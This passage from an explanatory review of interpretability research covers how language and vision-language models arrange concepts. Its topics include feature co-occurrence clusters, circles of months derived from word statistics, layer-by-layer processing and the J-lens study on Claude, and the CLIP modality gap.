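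The classifier did better, on an accuracy scale marked from 0.5 (chance for two groups) to 0.8. So a feature's direction contains a fair amount of information about where the feature is active, though clustering by direction alone recovers little of it. This suggests the groups lie towards different sides of activation space without forming clearly separated clumps.

Both tests use a null hypothesis in which direction and co-occurrence are completely unrelated. Rejecting it was worthwhile, since the simplest toy models of superposition spread features as far apart as they can. But several less interesting explanations would also pass:

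- Features might vary smoothly from technical to conversational, in which case almost any cut across that range would look highly significant.
- Feature splitting could contribute. If an SAE divides base64 into letters and digits, the resulting features have similar directions and turn up in the same files, so they add to the agreement even if no larger group exists.
- The text alone might produce the pattern, whatever the model does with it.

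The relationship at least isn't limited to the largest groups. Li and colleagues also calculated phi between each feature and its nearest neighbours by angle, and closer neighbours had higher values. The effect was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

### Smaller and larger patterns

Li and colleagues also searched for structure among small sets of concepts. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If the steps are parallel but differ in length, the words form a trapezoid. To find such shapes, the researchers subtracted pairs of vectors and clustered the differences, expecting one cluster for each relation, such as country to capital.

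This search found mostly noise among the SAE features. The parallel steps from countries to their capitals appeared instead in the model's own activations for words with known relations, after the researchers removed distractors such as word length. They did this with linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate different relations while keeping examples of the same relation close together.

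This method uses the known relations to choose its directions, so the clusters were bound to tighten somewhat. The result is decent evidence that the activations contain parallelograms once the right distractors are removed. It doesn't support the claim that SAE features are arranged in parallelograms, though people sometimes cite the paper for that.

At the largest scale, the researchers treated all the feature directions as a cloud of points and measured its shape. A cloud's principal components are the directions along which its points vary most, in decreasing order. In a round random cloud, the variance would be nearly the same along each. In Gemma, it falls roughly as a power law. At layer 12 the exponent is −0.47, so the hundredth component has about 11% of the variance of the first. At layers 0 and 24 the exponents are −0.24 and −0.25, so the hundredth component has about a third.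 The variance is therefore concentrated in fewer directions in the middle of the model. This pattern is much weaker in the model's activations than in the SAE features, so part of it may come from the SAE.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why any of this structure forms.

### When overlap helps

In the toy model with independent features, overlap between two directions only causes errors. Prieto and colleagues argue that when features tend to occur together, overlap can instead make the readings more accurate.

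They trained the same kind of network as Elhage and colleagues, but on real text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The network compresses this list into a few hundred numbers and then rebuilds it. Its reading for word i is

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i)

Here w_i is the direction for word i, f_i is 1 or 0, and b_i is the bias. The first term is the word's own contribution, and the sum is the interference from the other words in the passage.

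Suppose the direction for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7 and overlaps by 0.3 with each of the directions for "December" and "carols", and the bias is −0.3. In a passage with all three words, the reading for "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, which is correct. If "Christmas" appears alone, the reading is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If only "December" appears, it is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the bias prevents a false positive. Prieto and colleagues call helpful overlap constructive interference.

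Their trained network behaves much like this. Its reading for "Christmas" is about 0.2 when no other word is present, and gets closer to 1 when words such as "December" are also present. The effect is more extreme for "Beatles", which the network can barely detect in isolation. In real passages, it captures more than half of the word's variation, and the surrounding words improve the reading in 81% of the passages where "Beatles" appears.

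Compression is one reason features form clusters. When the network had only 200 dimensions to represent 10,000 words, the words' directions formed visible clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker.

The other reason is weight decay, a standard part of training that penalises large weights. Adding it made the clusters reappear at 800 dimensions, because clustering reduces the total squared length of all the directions. If the network uses the ReLU to remove interference, each direction needs a length of about 1, so representing all 10,000 words takes a total of about 10,000. If it projects the words onto 200 shared dimensions, so that related words reinforce one another, the total is only 200. This second strategy works well only if a few patterns of co-occurrence account for most of the variation in the data, which is roughly true of text.

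Real networks can mix the two. In one network with 800 dimensions, a decoder without a ReLU could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

Co-occurrence can give a cluster a particular shape, as it does with the months. On Wikipedia, January appears more often with December and February than with August. The network's directions reflect this, so the twelve months form a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they go with. The circle also helps prevent a passage that lists all twelve months from falsely activating "Christmas", because the months point in every direction around the circle and their contributions almost cancel out.

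With enough dimensions, though, the months move to right angles to one another and the circle disappears, while the Roman numerals still keep their order at that size. So whether the months form a circle depends on the number of dimensions as well as on their cyclical order. Similarly, in a simple experiment, a network with a ReLU arranged twelve artificial features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and at right angles when it had twelve.

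A network can also place a concept in the right cluster without representing it well. In the 200-dimensional network, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network could only partly rebuild many of them. Even words for which it captured less than 30% of the variation clustered by meaning, so the network had in effect encoded which words belong together before it had the capacity to distinguish them reliably.

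The setup is deliberately simple, and a list of words is very different from a language model's internal state. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circle in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to report which words had already appeared, which is very similar to the original task.

### Circles and trees from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months mathematically. They start from word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word a vector using only which words appear near it. Its vectors depend on a score for each pair of words:

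M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j near each other, and P_i P_j is what it would be if the words were unrelated. A pair that occurs together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance scores 0.4.

The key assumption is that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, which turns out to be a good approximation. Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Let each season score 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one:

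| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coordinates come from this matrix's eigenvectors, patterns that the matrix rescales without changing their shape. One has the same value for all four seasons, so it doesn't distinguish them. Of the others, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have a scaling factor, or eigenvalue, of 0.8, while (1, −1, 1, −1) has 0.2. Word2vec weights each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue. The two strong patterns place spring, summer, autumn and winter in order at the corners of a square, and the weak one shifts them alternately up and down. With twelve months, the square becomes a circle and the weaker patterns add ripples.

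The same reasoning predicts an open curve for historical years, because years don't repeat in a cycle as months do. It also predicts that the representations of American states vary smoothly with their location on the map. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word2vec-style vectors and similar ones in large language models.

The months still formed a circle, in the right order, in 1,000-dimensional vectors after all co-occurrences between one month and another were deleted from the Wikipedia statistics. Their order could be recovered from the other words they appear with. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so January and February resemble each other because they appear with similar words. A cluster can therefore hold together even if its members seldom appear in the same text, and counting how often two features co-occur will not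 reveal this.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the argument to categories. They use WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of "is a" relations (an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal). Words closer together in the tree tend to co-occur more often. In their fitted curve for organisms, the co-occurrence score falls to about 29% of its previous value with each extra step between words.

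From this they prove that the principal components should divide the tree from coarse to fine. For organisms, an early component separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They tested this on many small trees of 15 words, both in word2vec and in the final matrix of Gemma 2B, which scores possible next tokens. Both matched the prediction far better than they did with the words shuffled. The same principle may explain why Li and colleagues' clustering separates code from English before it divides English, since spectral clustering also relies on the leading eigenvectors of a similarity matrix.

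Park and colleagues had proposed that models represent the difference between an animal and a bird at right angles to the animal direction because this is useful, since a model could then turn a bird into a fish without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors that perform no task and were built only from their fitted co-occurrence curve. They conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." The first half of that conclusion seems to me a fair reading of their evidence, but the second half goes somewhat further than a test on Gemma's final matrix can support.

 

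Word counts also leave a puzzle about language models, which predict the next word from long contexts that mostly occur only once. A theory called neural collapse predicts that if every context has a single right answer and training continues long enough, the model's representations of contexts with different answers will end up equally far apart, however similar the contexts' meanings. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this on small transformers. In the simplest task, each of 800 inputs contains a colour and a shape, and the answer is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels marks "red circle" as closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

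After 30 passes through the data, the models had grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. By 10,000 passes, this grouping had weakened and the labels were closer to being equally far apart. Larger models showed both stages more clearly, so a shortage of dimensions can't be the only reason clusters form.

Co-occurrence still matters here, because every shade of red comes before the same four labels even though each whole input is unique. But the experiment shows that clusters can depend on how long a model has trained. Language models typically see most of their data only once or a few times, so they may never reach the later stage. Zhao and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to that kind of training.

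### From cluster to module

Co-occurrence can't establish that the code-and-mathematics group is a functional module for programming, meaning a set of units that Gemma needs for that family of tasks and largely doesn't need for others. Documents on one subject activate many features together whether or not those features take part in the same computation.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 blocks are code. One feature tracks open brackets, and another tracks comments written in English. Each is active in 80 of the code blocks and nowhere else. Within the code blocks they are independent, so both are active in 64 of them. Phi is 0.78 across all 1,000 blocks, higher than for France and Paris in the earlier example, but exactly 0 within the 100 code blocks, so the correlation arises entirely because both features are active only in code.

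Li and colleagues calculated their scores across all types of document together, so this effect probably explains a good part of their groups. Calculating phi separately within each type, such as code or dialogue, would be an easy way to find out how much. Any dependence that remained would be more interesting, though it could still come from narrower subjects, such as web pages within code.

Clustering by co-occurrence can just as easily separate features that belong to the same module. Features for Iceland and Paraguay rarely fire in the same document, but a model may well use the same attention heads to look up both capitals. The clustering would scatter the parts of such a module among topics such as geography and football.

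The same shape can arise for different reasons, so directions don't settle the matter either. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and another to give the compass direction from one American city to another. They presented each pair only once, so no pair appeared more often than any other. The first network still arranged its numbers in circles, and the second arranged its cities as a map, because the tasks require those coordinates.

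In both cases the researchers checked that the network used the shape. When they kept only the coordinates and replaced the other dimensions, over 90% of the space, with average values, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the cities and from 100% to 94% on the addition. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22% and 3%. The circle of numbers would look much like the circle of months in a picture, so only the intervention shows that the network calculates with the circle of numbers.

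A similar test of the code-and-mathematics group would remove its features and check whether Gemma loses the ability to write code but can still hold a conversation. In the two-way split, the group contains roughly half of all the features, and removing that many would probably damage almost anything the model does. The test would therefore have to show that removing the group harms code much more than removing an equally active set of features chosen at random does.

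## From early layers to late ones

Li and colleagues clustered the features of one layer at a time, so we can't tell from their groups which concepts a network works out early and which late. Some ordering by depth is almost inevitable, since a model can hardly find a country's capital before it has identified the country. It is much less obvious that the order stays the same across inputs, or that concepts of the same kind appear at the same depth.

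### Edges before objects, grammar before meaning

In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus studied a convolutional network that names the object in a photograph, and traced the strongest responses of individual units back to the pixels that caused them. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in various poses. This is partly due to the network's design, since an early unit receives input from only a small patch of the image and so can't respond to a whole dog. The late units may also respond to whole objects less than they appear to, since Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that such networks tend to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

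Transformers have no such restriction, because attention can connect distant words from the first layer on. Tenney, Das and Pavlick nevertheless found an order in the 24-layer version of BERT in 2019. They trained probes for eight kinds of linguistic label, let each probe use all the layers up to layer ℓ, and noted how much its score S improved as they added layers. A weighted average of the improvements gives the depth at which a property typically becomes readable:

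expected layer = Σ ℓ (S_ℓ − S_ℓ₋₁) / Σ (S_ℓ − S_ℓ₋₁)

A task's expected layer is an average of the layer numbers, weighted by how much adding each layer improves the score. If layer 2 adds 30 points, layer 10 adds 10 and no other layer helps, the expected layer is (2 × 30 + 10 × 10) / 40 = 4. In BERT, the expected layer was 3.4 for parts of speech, 5.7 for grammatical dependencies, 6.5 for semantic roles (who did what to whom) and 9.5 for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software worked through much the same steps in the same order.

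These averages hide a lot of variation, as Tenney and colleagues pointed out. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled Toronto as a place, while probes on later layers correctly labelled it as an organisation, the team.

The averages also depend on the test examples. Suppose BERT resolves a label at layer 2 when the relevant words are adjacent and at layer 10 when they are far apart. The expected layer is then 3.6 if the words are adjacent in 80% of the examples, and 8.4 if they are adjacent in only 20%. In 2021, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend showed that they could obtain 196 different orders of seven tasks by changing the mix of short and long distances in the data. In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn judged the evidence for a pipeline in BERT inconclusive, and found stronger regularities when they took other factors into account, such as a token's position in the sentence.

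Properties that depend on a few neighbouring words probably tend to become readable in early layers, but the layers where syntax and meaning become readable overlap heavily. Probes also show only what is readable at each layer, not what the model uses there.

### Removing layers and comparing them

In 2024, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers from language models or swapped two neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while deleting a middle layer did little.

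They proposed four stages of inference, based on this and other measurements. The earliest layers combine tokens into words and phrases, and the next ones build up information about the entities and the task. Later layers start to favour particular next tokens, and the last few sharpen the prediction by suppressing irrelevant information. The boundaries between stages must be fairly blurred, though. Swapping two middle layers should usually ruin the result if they perform a fixed sequence of steps, but it usually doesn't, so neighbouring layers seem to do similar and partly interchangeable work.

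In 2025, Skean and colleagues compared layers by turning each layer's activations into a summary of the input text and testing the summaries on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In each language model, a layer near the middle had a higher average score than the last layer, by between 2% and 16%. Most of the image models they tested had their best layers near the end. The exception was a model trained to predict the next patch of an image, which suggests that the middle layers' advantage comes more from predicting the next piece of an input than from language. A model's last layers may discard information that is useful for other tasks because they have to produce a prediction of the next token.

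### What the Jacobian lens measures

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 Anthropic study that reported the France-to-China swap, describes the middle layers in much more detail. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The simplest way to read a middle layer is the logit lens. It applies the model's final matrix, W_U, directly to the residual stream, as if no layers remained. This works well in late layers but often gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones, because the model's internal format changes with depth. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers do on average.

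Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and change one of its numbers very slightly. The numbers in the final layer then change too, both at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of all these rates of change. The researchers computed it on 1,000 short texts and averaged over the texts and over the pairs of positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all texts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

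To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and treat the result as if it came from the final layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, and these vectors are the directions the researchers exchanged in the France-to-China swap.

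The averaging removes effects specific to one text. Suppose nudging the activation along direction A raises the score for "France" by 2, 1, 0 and 1 in four texts, while nudging it along direction B raises the score by 4 in one text but lowers it by 1, 2 and 1 in the others. B has the largest single effect, but its average effect is 0 and A's is 1. The J-lens vector for "France" would therefore point along A.

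The choice of lens also affects where a concept seems to appear. On one question with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments in the earlier layers. The tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, showed "red" a little over a third of the way through the model. It is the best of the three at predicting what the model will say, but it never ranked "Mars" first on this question.

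### Three bands of layers

The researchers measure depth on a scale from 0 to 100. The early band, where the J-lens gives mostly noise, ends at about 38. The middle band, which holds abstract concepts, ends at about 92, after which next-token predictions predominate. Within the middle band, a concept often persists across several neighbouring tokens.

Several measurements place the boundaries at similar depths. One compares every pair of layers by the pattern of similarities among their J-lens vectors, and the layers fall into early, middle and late blocks. Others track how often the lens predicts the next token, how strongly its scores favour a few words, and how long the same word keeps the highest score. The researchers note that the transition is more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

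All of these measurements use the lens, so the early band might only be the region where the lens fails. To check, the researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Without using the lens, they measured how far the activation lay along the line between its values for the two unmixed countries. In early layers, the position followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 onwards, it was usually close to one country or the other, and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed.

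So a real change does happen in that part of the model. But the switch sharpened over a long stretch, roughly layers 21 to 42, and the test used only country names. The researchers acknowledge that the test also doesn't rule out that the early layers contain concepts in a form the J-lens can't read.

### A small part of a busy layer

The middle layers contain far more than the concepts the lens displays. The researchers define the J-space as all positively weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. In the middle layers, about 25 of these vectors are active at a typical position, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Most SAE features in these layers also lie outside the J-space, and many of those track syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

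Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 readings in at least one middle layer, and only one or two were in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the first few words, including animals it hadn't read yet. They disappeared within a few words after the list switched to colours. The model seems to represent a category by activating many of its members together, so the groups in the J-space here are topics, at least for simple lists.

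Calculations compete for space more than topics do. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence, the two topics appeared at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When it had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the fruit and the computed answer almost never appeared together. With both tasks, the answer reached the top five readings somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when arithmetic was the only extra task.

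### Swapping the steps of a calculation

The swap experiments test whether the model uses what the lens displays. A swap measures how much of each of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged.

For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the matching new answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" vector had worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken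 effect at the same depth.

The J-space also affects the answer far more than its size suggests. The researchers built a direction for each hidden concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside usually accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the part outside did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers prevented it from altering the J-space further on.

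Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence of order. When Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 ranked first at a depth of about 71, 42 followed about eight points later, and 49 appeared only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the numbers mattered at these depths. All three are two-digit numbers, and so the same kind of concept, which suggests that in this case depth depends on the step of the calculation rather than the type of concept. If 42 were the result of the first step in another calculation, it would presumably appear earlier.

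### What survives suppression

The researchers suppressed the J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. They kept any vector whose word was among the unaltered model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

They then tested fourteen abilities. Even the heaviest suppression barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, find the odd one out, extract answers from a passage, classify sentiment, or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, trivia, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, probably because it could read the intermediate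 results in its own text.

The researchers interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But the tasks the model could still do mostly involve choosing between given options or copying from a given text, while the tasks it did worse on require it to come up with its own words. J-lens vectors are, by construction, directions for producing words. Sparing the likely next tokens only partly solves this problem, because it doesn't protect words the model plans to use several tokens later. Trivia questions are also a poor fit for the category of flexible reasoning, since they often need only one fact.

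An experiment on line length separates the two kinds of use more cleanly, because it changes the task but not the information. When the model was asked to continue a passage with lines of similar length, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Replacing the vectors for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties made no difference. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and it answered "46". The same replacement changed the answer to "65". The pattern held across eleven passages.

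The reverse can also happen. When the model was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" appeared in its J-space, but the output of a probe restricted to the rest of the activation hardly changed. So even within one band of layers, a model can represent the same property in two forms and change one without changing the other.

### How far the workspace comparison goes

The study takes its central idea from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which many specialised processors work separately and share selected information through a limited-capacity channel. It claims only a partial match in Claude. It doesn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, and information in a transformer passes through the layers once instead of circulating in loops. Anthropic also says the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences or feelings.

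The lens has one vector per token, so it shows "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". The researchers built a variant from passages that lead up to a chosen word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, though it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Neither version shows how concepts relate to one another, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs. The researchers also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

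Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, were enthusiastic, but in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) they point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions run through the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts specialised cells in the brain. They also suspect that the figure of 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens can stand for one idea. Anthropic ran some of its experiments, including the one with blended inputs, in response to their questions, so their commentary is not an independent check on the study.

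Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they question whether these representations form one system, because each might become available through its own mechanism. One piece of evidence for a single system is that the next MLP layer amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. But the J-lens selects directions by their effect on later output, so it would probably find influential ones even if they had little else in common. Some attention heads copy J-space content especially well, which is better evidence, though Butlin and colleagues note that the heads' copying scores are averages and that each head might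 handle only a fragment of the space.

The same collection contains Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Anthropic has released its code, so other groups can test whether the three bands and the effects of suppression also appear in models outside the Claude family.

### Appearing at a layer and being confined to it

It is misleading to say that a concept is "in" the layer where it first becomes readable, because the residual stream is a running total. If layer 10 adds 3 units along the France direction, those 3 units are still there at layer 30 unless a layer in between has subtracted them, so a probe could find France at every layer from 10 onwards. Tenney and colleagues' expected layer avoids counting the same information repeatedly because it counts only improvements, but it locates where information arrives, not the full range of layers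 that contain it.

A concept can also disappear from a J-lens reading while remaining in the residual stream. The lens ranks words by their relative strength, so "France" falls if later layers strengthen other words. The same concept can also appear at different layers for different token positions, as France does at its own token and at "is" in "The capital of France is".

One of the Anthropic experiments shows that a concept present across many layers can have different effects at different depths. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between depths 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it between 38 and 54 barely affected the model's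 ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. The middle layers evidently use the vector to suppress the obvious answer. Since the model could still name France with the vector removed from these layers, the information must have reached the later layers in another form or been recomputed there from the sentence.

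## Grouping by input: images, text and languages

Most of the evidence on depth in language models came from text, much of it English. Tests with photographs and other languages can show whether networks also group concepts by type of input.

A modality-specific representation, such as a feature for photographs of dogs, is active for only one type of input. A shared representation is a neuron or direction that responds to the same concept in several types of input. A bridging pair is two modality-specific features, such as one for dog photographs and one for captions about dogs, that are active on matching inputs and point in similar directions. The same terms apply to languages, with French and English in place of images and text.

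### CLIP's neurons and the modality gap

CLIP consists of two separate networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Researchers call these final vectors embeddings. Contrastive training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers it between the picture and other captions.

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that CLIP has neurons that respond to a concept in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Liang and colleagues reported in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in two completely separate regions, and they named this separation the modality gap. The gap seems odd in a network with neurons that respond to the same concept in different forms.

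Part of the explanation is that the spider neuron is in the image encoder. It responds to the written word when the word appears in an image, for example on a sign. Captions go through the text encoder, so the neuron never responds to them.

The gap is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, because contrastive training only requires the right caption to be closer than the wrong ones. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, which stand for "image", "text", "dog" and "cat":

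| Input | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the dog photo |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Cat photo | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Dog caption | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 0.2 |
| Cat caption | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 |

The dog photo is much closer to the cat photo than to either caption, but it is closer to the right caption than to the wrong one. The usual measure of the gap scales every embedding to length 1 and takes the distance between the two averages:

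gap = ‖average image embedding − average text embedding‖

The gap between images and text here is 1.26. Yet the direction for "dog" is exactly the same in both, and it is at right angles to the direction that separates images from text. Images and text can therefore share concepts even when the gap between them is large.

Researchers still disagree about why the gap forms. Networks with random weights tend to map all their inputs to a narrow cone of directions, even when the inputs are noise. *Mind the Gap* argues that the two encoders start out with different cones and that contrastive training preserves the separation. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap emerges even when training starts without one, so the cones can't be the main cause. It attributes the gap to images containing more information than their captions. For example, a photograph shows a dog's colour, the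 sofa and the light from the window, while the caption may only mention a dog.

*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment that excluded the causes proposed in earlier work. A gap still remained at the end of training, which suggests that contrastive training itself causes it. Other researchers suspect mismatched pairs in the data or insufficient training. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that most of these studies tested their explanations on only a small number of data pairs. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) states that there is still no mechanistic account of how the gap emerges.

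In the example, removing the "image" and "text" numbers would close the gap and make the right caption easier to find. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that, in real embeddings, the difference between the averages explains most of the gap but not the whole mismatch between the two sets. It also notes that attempts to remove the gap, by shifting the averages together or deleting the few dimensions responsible, have nearly always made the embeddings worse at tasks that connect images with text. In *Mind the Gap*, widening the gap even improved CLIP on some tasks. Whatever separates the modalities seems to be mixed with information that the model uses.

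### Features that respond to one type of input

The gap describes whole embeddings, so individual concepts could still be shared. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for such concepts with SAEs in four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They trained the SAEs on 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and gave each feature a modality score:

modality score = average activation on images / (average activation on images + average activation on text)

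A feature that averages 0.30 on images and 0.02 on text scores 0.30 / 0.32, or about 0.94. A score of 0 means the feature is active only on text, and 0.5 means it is equally active on both.

In all four models, most scores were close to 0 or 1. Some features scored around 0.5, but features for a single modality accounted for nearly all the total activity. These heavily used features were also the ones that recurred across random seeds, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

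The features' directions gave a different result. The researchers projected every embedding onto each feature's direction and checked how well the resulting number separated images from text. A direction at right angles to whatever distinguishes the two should do no better than guessing. Many features came close to that, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although the most heavily used features generally separated images from text well.

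Papadimitriou and colleagues explain how a feature can point in a neutral direction and still respond to only one modality. An SAE sets weak activations to zero. Suppose the reading along a "dog" direction is 0.50 for dog photographs and 0.45 for captions about dogs, and the SAE keeps only readings above 0.48. The feature is active only on photographs and has a modality score of 1, even though the photograph and caption embeddings contain nearly the same amount of "dog".

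To find bridging pairs, they used a bridge score, which has the same form as Costa and Tolooshams' measure of interaction but takes one activation from an image and the other from its caption:

B_ij = (d_i · d_j) × average of f_i(image) f_j(caption), over matching pairs

Suppose an image feature for surfboards and a text feature for surfing are both active at strength 0.5 on the same 10% of pairs. The average product is 0.025. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the bridge score is 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.015, and if the directions are at right angles, it is 0. In the real data, the surfboard feature had strong bridges to a group of related text features. One weakness of the score is that it doesn't compare the average product with the value expected by chance, so two very common features can score well even if they have little to do with each other.

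### How much of the split comes from the SAE

An SAE could split a concept by modality even if the model doesn't, for the same reason that it can learn a "blue square" feature. In the four-number example, an "image" feature at strength 2 and a "dog" feature at strength 1 describe the dog photo with a total activity of 3, while a single "dog photo" feature needs only 2.24. Training would therefore favour separate features for dog photos and dog captions, even though the embeddings contain one "dog" direction.

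Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, tested a different kind of SAE, based on an older method called matching pursuit. It repeatedly picks the one feature that best fits the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and continues with what is left. Given the dog photo (2, 0, 1, 0), it might pick "image" first, which leaves (0, 0, 1, 0). Given the dog caption, it might pick "text" first, which leaves the same vector. It would then pick the same "dog" feature for both.

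On CLIP, the modality scores of ordinary SAEs clustered at the extremes, while the matching pursuit SAE had many features with scores in the middle. The researchers report similar results for the other three models that Papadimitriou and colleagues studied. In separate tests on image models, including CLIP, matching pursuit also reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active features, so its shared features don't seem to make its reconstructions less accurate. However, it has its own bias because it always removes the largest component first, and the researchers don't present it as a generally superior SAE.

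Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found evidence that part of the split comes from the model itself. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then paired features whose activity rose and fell together on matching images and captions. If a concept had the same direction in both modalities, paired features should point the same way. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, they usually didn't, even when their activities had a correlation of 0.8 or more. The activities of CLIP's two baseball features had a correlation of 0.67, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

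These differences probably don't just reflect the modality gap, because each SAE had its own bias term, which can absorb a constant offset. Some of the differences could be noise from the SAEs' random seeds. Running the same comparison on two image SAEs trained with different seeds would show how much noise to expect.

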